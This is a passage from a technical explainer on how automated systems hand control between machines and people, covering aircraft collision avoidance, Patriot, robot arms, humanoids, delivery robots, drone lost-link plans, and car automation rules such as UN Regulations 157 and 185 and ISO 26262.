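| Auto GCAS | 1.7 s in the diving example | A brief, unwanted climb |
| TCAS | 15–35 s | A small change of height |
| Automatic emergency braking | 1.7 s at 100 km/h | Sudden braking, perhaps a crash from behind |
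| Patriot | About a minute in the Tornado case | The death of a friendly crew |

The expected-cost comparison from the school-bus example also works here, with one addition: q, the probability that a person, if asked, would prevent the harm in time. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, H the harm it would do, and C the harm of acting on a false alarm. Assume that the machine's action always works and that people always reject false alarms. Asking then has an expected cost of p(1 − q)H, and acting immediately has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Acting is better if

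p > C/(C + (1 − q)H).

| Chance that a person responds in time (q) | Certainty needed if the hazard is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm | Certainty needed if they are equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 90% | 1% | 91% |
| 99% | 9% | 99% |

Having little time favours automatic action because it lowers q. A reversible or low-harm action lowers C. A well-defined hazard and reliable sensors raise p, because fewer of the machine's interventions are false. Terrain ahead, for example, is a much better-defined hazard than a possibly hostile aircraft, and the F-16 can check for it using a map.

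Patriot did badly on these conditions even though time was short. If killing a friendly crew is as bad as losing the people on the ground, the probability that the target is a threat has to be above 50% before the machine fires, even when nobody could answer in time. That threshold is hard to reach when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

Nuisance braking frightens drivers for a moment and can annoy them into switching the system off, so designers should include that risk in C too.

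### When a human veto works

People sometimes have information that the machine lacks, which is a good reason to let them overrule automatic action. A lorry driver, for example, can see that an "obstacle" is a shadow. But automatic action is needed because time is short, and waiting for a veto uses up some of that time. A car at 130 km/h travels 181 m during a five-second wait for objections. It travels only 36 m during a one-second wait, like the one in Tempe, but most people can't object that quickly.

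The machine should usually act first and let the person cancel. Defence Blog reports that Auto GCAS has a pilot override, and a car can let the driver cancel braking with the accelerator. This approach loses no time when the hazard is real, but cancelling after a false alarm doesn't undo everything. A driver who cancels braking at 8 m/s² after one second has already slowed by 29 km/h, which could surprise the driver behind.

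Cancelling an action afterwards doesn't help if it is irreversible, as when a missile has already hit an aircraft. A veto is also of little use if the person sees only the machine's conclusion, as the Patriot crew did. If a pilot is unconscious, the absence of a veto doesn't mean consent. A disoriented pilot may cancel a correct pull-up, so an override that is too easy to trigger can defeat the system's purpose.

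Überlingen also shows that when two machines coordinate their actions, overruling one can make the other's action dangerous. Pilots may therefore depart from a TCAS instruction only if following it would endanger the aircraft, not simply because a controller has a different plan.

If people have no time for a useful veto, they can still decide beforehand where and when the machine may act. A Patriot commander could have allowed automatic fire only against ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft were nearby, and required separate confirmation for everything else. That might have saved the Tornado, but it would have put the battery's crew at greater risk if the anti-radiation missile had been real.

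## How do handovers differ for robots and drones?

A factory robot arm usually stops first and then signals for help. It is bolted to the floor, so it can stop in a fraction of a second and wait for hours, normally without endangering anyone. A walking robot may fall over if it switches off, and a drone can't stop in mid-air for long. A drone may also need help because it has lost contact with its operator, who then can't take control.

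### Robot arms stop before they ask

When a worker comes too close, a robot arm makes a protective stop, which halts its movement but keeps its place in the program so it can resume later. A switch on a gate or a laser scanner near the floor can trigger the stop, so nobody has to recognise the danger or press anything. If the arm stopped because of a jammed part, it can switch on a warning light and wait. At a rate of one part every 10 seconds, the factory makes 30 fewer parts during a five-minute wait.

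The main safety standard for these robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to The Robot Report, its 2025 revision took in the rules for robots that work alongside people, which used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. ISO (2025) still describes the new standard as a complement to ISO/TS 15066. The compliance firm IBF Solutions lists three kinds of collaboration that came from that earlier document. In hand-guided control, a worker leads the arm by hand. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the arm can press or strike. Speed and separation monitoring is meant to stop the arm before anyone can touch it while it is moving.

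For this last method, the robot's controller keeps checking that the person is at least a distance S away:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + d_s + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the delay before the robot starts to brake, T_s is the time it then takes to stop, and d_s is the distance it covers while stopping. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches past the point where the sensor detects the person, and Z covers errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

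Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to respond and the robot another 0.3 seconds to stop. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m, and the robot covers 0.10 m before it brakes and, at a steady deceleration, 0.15 m while it brakes. Together they cover 0.89 m. If the allowances are 0.85 m for C, because the scanner detects legs but not outstretched arms, and 0.10 m for Z, the robot has to begin its stop when the person is 1.84 m away.

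A robot that slows down as someone approaches can let them get closer before it has to stop. The table uses the same deceleration and illustrative allowances throughout.

| Robot's speed | Person's travel | Robot's travel | Distance with allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.80 m | 2.87 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 1.84 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.09 m | 1.44 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 1.26 m |

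The robot's formula has no term for the person's reaction time. It assumes that the person keeps walking and never reacts, so a distracted worker is as safe as an alert one. In the earlier car examples, the 2.7 seconds the fallback user needed to react used up much of the distance to the obstacle.

That protection depends on an accurate stopping time. A heavy load or a fully extended arm can slow braking. If braking takes 0.5 seconds instead of 0.3, the robot needs another 0.42 m, and an engineer who measured the stopping time with an empty gripper would have set the distance too short. The distance could also be too short if the worker runs instead of walking.

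Stopping a robot can itself cause harm. An arm that has pinned somebody against a table may keep pressing when its brakes lock, and a vacuum gripper that loses power can drop its load. Engineers therefore have to work out how to free a trapped person, and what will hold the load, once the robot has stopped. The standard leaves out some of the hardest cases, such as molten metal and workplaces open to the public.

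People sometimes have to work close to a moving robot arm, for example to teach it a new path. They often hold a three-position switch that lets the arm move only while they press it halfway. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the arm, and a startled worker is likely to do one or the other. A startled driver has no such protection, because a sudden jerk of the steering wheel can cause a crash.

Restarting a fenced robot needs more care than stopping it. If the only sensor is a switch on the gate, the robot can't detect a second worker who is still inside. The reset button therefore belongs outside the fence, where it can't be reached from inside and the person pressing it can see the whole area. That person can take as long as they need to check, which a fallback user in a car can rarely do.

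### Robots that fall when they stop

A humanoid robot has to keep moving its joints slightly to stand still. Without power, it may topple if its joints lock or collapse if they go limp. A stop that would make a robot arm safe can therefore make a heavy humanoid fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

Suppose a robot 1.7 m tall is leaning 5 degrees past its point of balance when its joints lock. If its weight is spread evenly from its feet to its head, it falls like a rigid rod. At small angles, its lean after t seconds is

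θ = θ₀ cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(2L/3g).

L is the robot's height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, so τ is 0.34 seconds. The lean reaches 10 degrees after 0.45 seconds and 20 degrees after 0.70 seconds. In the full calculation, which also covers large angles, the robot hits the floor after about 1.2 seconds with its head moving at 25 km/h. A person who needed the average driver's 2.7 seconds to respond would be much too late to catch it.

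By the separation formula, a person would have to be about 3.8 m away when the fault occurred to stay clear of the falling robot. Somebody walking toward the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 2.1 m during a 0.1-second delay and the fall, and the robot's head lands up to 1.7 m from its feet. The total is more than four times the 0.89 m for the moving arm, although this robot was standing still. Most people would step back, but the calculation for the arm leaves that out too.

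The robot can stop more safely by crouching or kneeling under its own power and switching off only once it is low and stable. That might take two seconds, and the motors, battery and balance sensors all have to work throughout. A car that has to steer itself to the shoulder after a fault has a similar requirement. If the fault is in the leg motors, the robot may be unable to lower itself in a controlled way. This problem is most severe for tall two-legged robots, since a four-legged robot has less far to fall and can rest on its belly.

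Deciding how to stop a robot in an emergency is also harder. Suppose a humanoid is gripping a worker's wrist too tightly. Cutting the power may release the grip but bring the robot down on the worker. Leaving the power on keeps the robot upright but relies on the controller that just made the mistake. The emergency stop button could relax the arms first while separate electronics lower the body, but those electronics would then have to meet the same safety requirements as the button.

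Existing standards don't cover such machines well. According to the proposal for a new standard in MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance. ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, doesn't address industrial settings.

A committee is now writing ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap. ISO says the standard covers industrial robots on legs or wheels that need active control to balance and "could become unstable in the absence of power". The draft had reached committee consultation by June 2026, and a project to adopt it as a European standard had begun in January, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*. In *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, Novanta, a robot component supplier involved in the work, expected the standard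 to take three years from July 2025, which would mean publication around the middle of 2028.

Even then, it would cover only workplaces that keep the public out. It excludes household robots and any robot whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A robot that normally walks by itself but sometimes gives a remote operator control of its legs would seem to be covered, because it isn't solely under the operator's control. Its designers would still have to decide what keeps it upright if the operator's connection drops mid-step.

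For now, companies that use humanoids, especially two-legged ones, must themselves bear the risk of injury and damage from falls. A market analysis published as *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* calls the lack of safety rules and standards one of the most frequently mentioned barriers to large-scale use of humanoids. Finishing the standard would give buyers an agreed set of requirements to ask for, though it wouldn't make the robots fall less often.

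### When a delivery robot gets stuck

Wheeled robots in warehouses and on pavements can usually stop without falling over, so their requests for help resemble those of a robotaxi at low speed.

1. The robot detects that it is making no progress, for example because its wheels are turning but its position isn't changing, or because something has blocked its path for 20 seconds.
2. It tries to solve the problem by itself by backing up, turning or planning another route.
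3. If that fails, it stops and sends its position, a short video and the reason it is stuck.
4. A remote operator tells it to wait, marks a new route or drives it slowly past the obstacle.
5. If none of this works, somebody has to walk over and move it.

The last step can be dangerous in a warehouse, because the worker has to enter an area where other robots are moving. The control system can close off the aisles around the stuck robot until the worker has left, which avoids the expense of stopping every robot.

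How many robots one person can support depends on how often they ask. If a robot works for an average time N between requests and each request takes a person an average time I, the upper limit is

(N + I)/I robots per person.

Researchers call this number the fan-out. In the food-sorting experiment described earlier, Ren and colleagues' robot asked for help at 58% of its steps. Suppose each step took 20 seconds and each answer took 5. The robot would work for about 34 seconds between requests, so one person could support at most eight such robots, and would never get a pause. These times are invented, but a robot that asks this often clearly can't work in a large fleet with few people. Waymo, by comparison, had about one agent on duty for every 43 vehicles.

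A slow human response matters less for a delivery robot than for a car, as long as the robot has stopped in a good place. A robot waiting in the middle of a pavement may be harmless, but one waiting on a dropped kerb can leave a wheelchair user stranded in the road.

Road crossings are the most dangerous place to get stuck. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs 8 seconds to cross a 12-metre road. If it requests help halfway, it has 4 seconds left to cross, but the remote exchange in the earlier example took 5.4 seconds. The robot should therefore request help at the kerb. Once it is in the road, finishing the crossing or going back is normally better than waiting for an answer, unless a person or vehicle is in the way.

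### When a drone loses its link

Most drones that fly beyond their operator's view depend on a radio or mobile-phone connection, called the command-and-control link. A hill, interference or a failed mast can break it. The delays described earlier for remote cars can then last indefinitely, so the drone has to follow a plan that somebody chose before take-off.

A common plan for a drone with rotors has four stages.

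1. **Wait.** The drone hovers for a few seconds, because many interruptions are short. A drone with fixed wings has to circle instead.
2. **Climb.** It rises to a preset height, to clear obstacles and perhaps regain the signal.
3. **Return.** It flies home, either in a straight line or along a stored route. If the link comes back on the way, the operator can take over again.
4. **Land.** It comes down at its base, or at another preset site if it can't get that far.

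Each stage uses battery. Suppose a drone 3 km from home waits for 10 seconds, climbs 60 m at 4 m/s, returns at 15 m/s and descends 100 m at 2 m/s. The sequence takes 10 + 15 + 200 + 50 = 275 seconds. Against a headwind of 8 m/s, the return takes 429 seconds and the total rises to 504 seconds.

With 400 seconds of battery left, the drone gets home in still air but has to land 725 m short in the headwind. The operator could have avoided this by turning back at 2.3 km, the farthest point from which the drone could still have reached home. The important decision comes before anything has gone wrong, as it does with the car's backup controller.

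Every stage can also create a new hazard. During the 15-second climb, a helicopter flying at 50 m/s covers 750 m, so it could enter airspace that was clear when the climb began. The straight line home may cross a crowd or a recently erected crane. If the drone took off from a boat, the stored landing point may now be open water. Landing immediately avoids the flight home, but the drone could come down on a motorway.

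The best response depends on where the drone is when it loses the link. Landing at once may be safest over an empty field, but over a city it may be safer to follow a stored route to a rooftop pad. Planners can divide the route into segments and choose a landing site for each, as long as somebody checks on the day of the flight that the sites are still usable.

A failed mobile-phone mast can cut off a whole fleet at once, much as the San Francisco blackout affected many Waymo cars. If 20 drones all return to one pad that can take one landing a minute, the last waits 19 minutes, probably longer than its battery lasts. Several pads and staggered return routes reduce the problem. Assigning the drones different waiting heights prevents collisions but doesn't let them stay in the air any longer.

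Pilots and air traffic controllers also need to know what a drone will do when it loses its control link. A controller who knows that it will circle for two minutes and then leave to the north can keep other aircraft out of its way. A report by an advisory committee to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, includes recommendations for standard lost-link procedures, according to its contents list.

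### US rules for flights out of sight

In early December 2026, the United States still had no general rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The existing rules, known as Part 107, require most commercial drones to stay within view, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. Operators need a waiver or exemption to fly farther, according to AIN's *NBAA* (2025).

The FAA (2025) proposed a new set of rules, Part 108, in August 2025. Congress required the final version within 16 months of the proposal, by 7 December 2026. Days before that deadline, the rule was still under White House review, as it had been since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The FAA had already missed an earlier target of 1 February, which FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* attributes to a government shutdown and a reopened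 consultation.

The proposal would replace case-by-case waivers with two kinds of approval. Smaller or less risky operations would need a permit, and others would need a certificate, with closer oversight. A package delivery permit would allow up to 100 aircraft, according to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025). The company, rather than an individual remote pilot, would be responsible for safety and would have to appoint an operations supervisor.

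Flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft directly, could not have more of them than they can safely manage "under normal and emergency conditions". The emergency requirement could matter a great deal because many drones can lose their links at once. Suppose each lost link takes a coordinator three minutes of phone calls to controllers and landing sites. A coordinator with 20 drones could easily handle one lost link in an afternoon. If a mast failed and all 20 drones lost their links together, the calls would take an hour, and by then every drone would have landed or run out of battery. Staffing for an ordinary day would not be enough, as with Waymo's agents during the blackout.

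The proposed rule would require drones to carry lights and broadcast an identification signal, according to FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, and both can work after the operator loses the link to the aircraft. Operators would also have to report unplanned landings and losses of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. Those reports could eventually show how often lost-link plans work, provided that operators also record uneventful returns.

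The right-of-way rules are harder to reconcile with a lost link. Drones would have to give way to any aircraft that broadcasts its position through a system called ADS-B Out. A drone with its own receiver can do this without the operator, but a drone that depends on a receiver on the ground stops getting warnings when the link fails, and the operator can't steer it either.

Under certain circumstances, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. Their pilots would have to spot a small object against the landscape. A helicopter flying at 50 m/s covers 500 m in 10 seconds, and a drone that has just started to climb after losing its control link may not be where the pilot expects it. AVweb reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision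 avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

According to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026), the final rule may differ from the proposal, and its contents were not public when the FAA sent it for review. Pete Meachum, the transport department's chief of staff, has since indicated that the rule will closely follow what is already public.

### A safe stop matters more than a fast answer

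The table compares how soon each example machine could reach a stable stop. The times for the humanoid (two seconds) and the delivery robot (one second) are assumptions.

| Machine | Nearest stable stop | Time to reach it | What could go wrong there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm at 1 m/s | Where it is | 0.4 s | It keeps somebody pinned |
| Delivery robot on a pavement | Where it is | About 1 s | It blocks the way |
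| Humanoid | Crouching on the floor | About 2 s | Little, if it gets down under control |
| Car at 130 km/h | In its lane | 9 s | A vehicle hits it from behind |
| Drone 3 km from home | Its landing pad | 275 s | Another drone is using the pad |

How easily a machine can reach a safe state matters more than how much time it has. The drone has four and a half minutes, far more than any driver gets, but it can't use that time to consult a person without a link, and it may have no safe place to land closer to home. The humanoid can reach a stable position only while the parts that keep it upright still work. The robot arm has the least time but needs no human response, because it can stop safely where it is.

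The main difference is whether a safe stop is available. If one is, the machine can wait even if the operator answers slowly or never. Otherwise, it must keep enough power, control and room to reach a safe stop by itself, and a faster operator can only partly make up for the lack of one.

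## What do regulations and technical standards require?

The rules for cars give the person in the driver's seat different jobs. Under UN Regulation 171, the driver must supervise the whole time. Under Regulation 157, the driver may look away, and after signalling the driver to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself. The newer Regulation 185 contains few such numbers and relies mainly on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that its system is safe enough. Engineers also follow voluntary standards. One of these allows less reliable hardware if the engineers expect drivers to cope when it fails.

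### Assistance that the driver supervises

WP.29, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), votes on UN vehicle regulations. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) took effect on 22 September 2024 and covers driver control assistance systems, the UN's name for Level 2 systems. The driver remains responsible while using such a system, so legal responsibility does not change hands when it fails.

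The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objects to more permissive rules that the UN has since endorsed for these systems. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* quotes ETSC's automation specialist, Frank Mütze, who calls it "a recipe for disaster" to have drivers monitor a complex machine for long periods and then step in within a split second. The rules' main safeguard is requiring drivers to stay "visually engaged". A gaze check can detect a driver reading a phone with one hand on the wheel, which a steering-wheel sensor would miss, but it would not have detected a problem with the drivers in the test-track experiments who crashed while looking at the obstacle.

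### Regulation 157, second by second

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h. The system may drive only where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand".

| Time since the demand began | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Give a visual signal with sound or vibration, stop films on its own screens and keep driving |
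| 4 s at the latest | Make the warning stronger and add vibration, unless it is stationary |
| 10 s at the earliest | Start to stop by itself, with its hazard lights on |
| While stopping | Aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² |
| After stopping | Switch the system off and stay put until the driver acts |

After a severe failure, the car is allowed to skip the wait and brake harder. A car that can drive itself at more than 60 km/h must also be able to change lanes during the stop, for example to reach the shoulder.

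For a motorway exit or another event known in advance, the car must issue the takeover demand early enough that it can stop before reaching the event. At 100 km/h, it covers 278 m in ten seconds and needs another 96 m to brake, so the latest legal point for the demand is 374 m before the exit. At that speed, the exit is 13.5 seconds away, compared with 36 seconds in the exit example described earlier. The slowest driver in the study of unhurried takeovers needed 25.7 seconds, by which time a car that met only the legal minimum could already have stopped on the motorway.

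The car must demand that the driver take over as soon as it detects an unplanned event. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather and a load falling from a lorry. The ten-second wait for the driver does not allow the car to keep its speed while a hazard approaches.

The regulation treats a collision risk as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid the collision. The car must then brake as hard as necessary, swerve if appropriate, or do both. At 130 km/h, the threshold for a stationary obstacle is 130 m. The obstacle 250 m away in the first example is not yet an emergency, because steady braking at 2.6 m/s² from the moment of detection would stop the car in time. The lorry tyre that landed 60 m ahead in another early example is an emergency, and a car that braked instantly at 8 m/s² would still hit it at about 67 km/h. The regulation recognises that the system can't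 avoid every collision, but it doesn't allow the system to switch itself off because a situation has become too difficult.

For a slower vehicle that cuts in, the regulation is more exact. The system has to avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. The slower vehicle must hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it is about 30 cm into the lane, which is when the measurement applies. If the car is doing 130 km/h and the other vehicle 80 km/h, the limit is 1.5 seconds, or a gap of 21 m. The average driver in the takeover experiments would have needed 2.7 seconds just to respond.

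The system must also check that the driver is available by detecting at least two signs, such as a blink and a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Without them it must warn the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds it must issue a transition demand. If a driver falls asleep just after giving both signs, the system may take 30 seconds to detect the problem, 15 to warn the driver and at least 10 to wait after the transition demand. At 130 km/h, the car could travel 2 km before it starts to stop. This delay is acceptable only because the system can drive safely in the meantime.

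When a driver takes hold of the wheel after a transition demand, the system must confirm that they are attentive before ending the demand, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. To override the steering, the driver must exceed a threshold of force and duration that varies with how attentive they seem, so knocking the wheel with a knee should not give them control. The system may also suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision, which helps when the driver is startled but does harm when the sensors are wrong.

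Regulation 157 also rules out the kind of partial handover that confused some Autopilot drivers. When automated lane keeping switches off, the car may not automatically change to another function that keeps steering it or controlling its speed, although emergency braking stays on.

### The vote of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 voted for Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26, which apply to every kind of automated driving system (ADS) from Level 3 upwards. Their technical content is largely the same, but they belong to different treaties.

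The EU, Japan and South Korea follow the 1958 treaty, under which countries that apply a UN regulation recognise one another's approvals (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A global technical regulation (GTR) under the 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States, China and Canada, is a template that each country can choose to write into its own law.

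Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft. It becomes binding only if no more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object within six months of the notice. An early report, Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, expected it to enter into force in about a month.

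The new texts distinguish two kinds of automated driving feature. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, an ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user and must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. An ADSF-2 feature is designed to work without a fallback user. Some cars with this kind of feature may still have a steering wheel, so a passenger could ask to drive.

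To hand over control, the system follows a deactivation procedure and checks whether the user is "suitably engaged". In the June text, being suitably engaged involves touching the steering wheel and looking at the area relevant to driving. If the system can neither continue nor hand over, it has to reach a mitigated risk condition, usually a stop.

The biggest change from Regulation 157 is that the new texts set few numerical requirements. The law firm Sidley notes that the draft GTR required an ADS not to cause collisions and to detect relevant objects, but set no objective, quantitative performance requirements. The annexes contain a few numbers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises amendments proposed in May, which include a deceleration of 4 m/s² for the fallback, the same figure as in Regulation 157.

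### What the new text leaves unclear

In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC submitted a set of change requests to the working group that is responsible for both texts. The group had not adopted any of them at that point, so the last column of this table contains only proposals, taken from GlobalAutoRegs' summaries.

| Step | Regulation 157 | Proposed for Regulation 185 and GTR 26 |
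|---|---|---|
| Signal | Light with sound or vibration, stronger within 4 s | Signals to several senses throughout, stronger if the user doesn't re-engage as expected |
| Films on the car's screens | Stop when the demand starts | Stop when the deactivation procedure starts |
| Check on the person | Holding the wheel and attentive | Able to reach the controls, looking at relevant areas and responding appropriately |
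| Transfer of control | Driver takes the wheel, or overrides the system while holding it | System reduces its control gradually and may increase it again if the car becomes unsafe |
| Nobody takes over | Stop begins after 10 s at the earliest | Fallback when the available time runs out |
| Too little time to hand over | System handles the hazard itself | Fallback instead of a deactivation procedure |

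Several of these change requests would restore protections that the older regulation states explicitly. A manufacturer with a careful safety case would probably include most of these protections anyway, but the requests would make them compulsory.

The five proposers also want the text to state that advance notice of a handover doesn't start the deactivation procedure. In the motorway-exit example, the car played a soft chime 60 seconds before the exit and issued its command at 36 seconds. If the chime counted as the start, the driver's time would begin to run 24 seconds too early. Under the proposal on films, the car would also have to stop the film at the chime. Manufacturers might then leave out the chime, although early notice seems to help drivers.

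Another proposed change concerns passengers who ask to drive. The current wording could be read as requiring a car without a fallback user to start the handover procedure whenever a passenger asks, even if that passenger has just woken up and the car is travelling at 130 km/h. Under the proposal, the car would start the procedure only if it determined that the passenger was available to drive. If the passenger then failed to take over, the car could cancel the procedure and keep driving, but it would have to explain why.

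The proposed test of engagement fixes two problems. The June text refers to a single area that matters for driving, so a driver who checks a mirror before changing lanes might seem to be looking away from it. Regulation 157 already counts a look at the mirrors as attention. Touching the wheel is also weak evidence of readiness, since a person can do it while half asleep. The proposal would instead require a position from which the user can operate the controls, and an appropriate response to the transfer. That comes closer to testing whether the person has understood, but the text would still need to define "appropriate". For example, a car that waits for a correct steering movement may wait a long time on a straight road, where little steering is needed.

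The British government submitted a discussion paper that sorts the terms used for remote support into remote termination (disabling an automated feature until somebody lifts the ban), remote fleet management (watching without driving), remote assistance and remote driving. The paper proposes first agreeing on these categories and definitions in a supplement that adds no requirements. New requirements might follow, including for how a vehicle must perform when expected remote support does not arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout. The European Commission has separately proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

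The rules on stopping have a gap too. SAE pointed out in April that the proposal (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)) requires manufacturers to report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place, which it doesn't define. A car that stops in the middle of a junction might therefore not trigger such a report if nobody hits it.

Amendments will take time. The working group has asked for a mandate for a second phase with at least two rounds of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG activities for 2026 and beyond* also lists the change from automated driving to driver assistance among the subjects the group wants to improve. Regulation 157 forbids a car to make this kind of handover automatically.

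### Europe, Britain and China

The EU had its own rules for driverless vehicles before the UN vote. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It originally covered vehicles in a predefined area, journeys between fixed hubs, and automated parking, and the Commission has since amended it. These vehicles have no fallback user while driving themselves, so their approval depends on what the vehicle can do alone, or with a remote operator if the manufacturer's safety concept includes one. According to the Inside Global Tech article, the EU is expected to bring Regulation 185 into its approval system soon after adoption.

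Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person who could take over from an authorised self-driving car is the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, this person is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. They must still make sure that the car is insured and that children wear seat belts. The company behind the system answers to the regulator for how the car drives itself.

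When the car issues a transition demand, the user's immunity lasts for a transition period. The period must be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, but the Act doesn't specify a number of seconds. The immunity generally ends with the period, whether or not the user has taken the wheel. Suppose the period is ten seconds. If the car breaks a traffic rule after eight seconds, the user is immune, but after twelve they may not be. The car must still deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The immunity protects people from blame for the machine's driving better than ordinary traffic law does, but if the period is too short for slower drivers, they become responsible again before they can take control.

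China published GB 44721:2026, a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the fallback user of a Level 3 car doesn't take over, the system must be able to change lanes on its way to a minimal risk condition. Regulation 157 requires this only above 60 km/h. China's representative told a UN working party in January that the national rules build on the draft GTR but add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

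### The United States

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA investigates if something seems wrong, so perhaps nobody outside the company has to read the safety case before a car goes on sale. In Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it.

The United States had no federal safety standard specifically for automated driving in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that members of the 1998 treaty are expected to start a process to incorporate a GTR, and that a member that finds it can't do so tells WP.29 why. Congress and NHTSA can therefore adopt all, some or none of GTR 26.

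For now, NHTSA is updating voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a docket for comments on possible chapters, including remote assistance, safety cases, the interface between person and machine, and behaviour after a crash. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, and NHTSA may extend it. It plans to release drafts chapter by chapter.

NHTSA is also cutting back older rules. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that commenters on outdated standards told the agency which requirements for manual controls may hold back automated vehicles. Removing the requirement for a steering wheel makes sense for a robotaxi that never hands control to a person, but a Level 3 car will always need one.

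States decide which driverless vehicles may use their roads, and California does this through permits. It requires companies that test cars without a driver to keep a communication link between the car and a remote operator. From July 2026, a state law also lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Neither measure sets a time limit for a person to take over, since such cars have no fallback user.

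Federal crash reports could show how handovers go wrong. In March, NHTSA (2026) asked to extend its reporting programme for automated and Level 2 systems by three years, with fewer reporting duties. The product-testing organisation Consumer Reports (2026) wants reports to state whether the system had asked the person to intervene, whether it had started to stop and whether remote staff were involved. It also wants companies to report the miles their systems drive, because crash counts alone don't show how safe a system is.

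### How a standard counts on the driver

Carmakers use ISO 26262, a voluntary international standard, to decide how carefully to design a part whose failure could hurt somebody. Engineers rate each hazard in three ways. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure (E0 to E4) measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter. Controllability (C0 to C3) measures how well the driver or others could avoid the harm.

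The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). If all three ratings are 1 or higher, engineers can add them to find the level. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For totals below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose an electronic fault could prevent a Level 2 car from slowing for traffic ahead on a motorway. A crash could kill, so the severity is S3, and cars follow other traffic so often that the exposure is E4. The automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) then depends only on how easily the driver could avoid the crash.

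| Controllability | Drivers expected to avoid harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | At least 99% | B |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3 | Less than 90% | D |

In the test-track experiments, 28% of drivers crashed when the automation failed to deal with an obstacle. The other 72% are well short of the 90% needed even for C2, so on this evidence the rating should be C3. An engineer who assumes that an attentive driver will brake might choose C1 instead, which would lower the required level from D to B.

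The standard's target for random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours at level D and one per 10 million at level B. If a million cars each use the function for 300 hours a year, hardware that just meets the targets will fail 3 times a year at level D and 30 times at level B. An engineer who rates the function C1 expects at most 1% of those 30 failures to end in a crash, or 0.3 crashes a year. If 28% do, there will be 8.4 crashes a year. With the same drivers, level D hardware would have kept the number to about 0.8.

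The test-track figure is only a rough substitute because it comes from a staged limitation, not a broken part. But the driver's task is much the same, since in both cases they have to notice that the car isn't braking.

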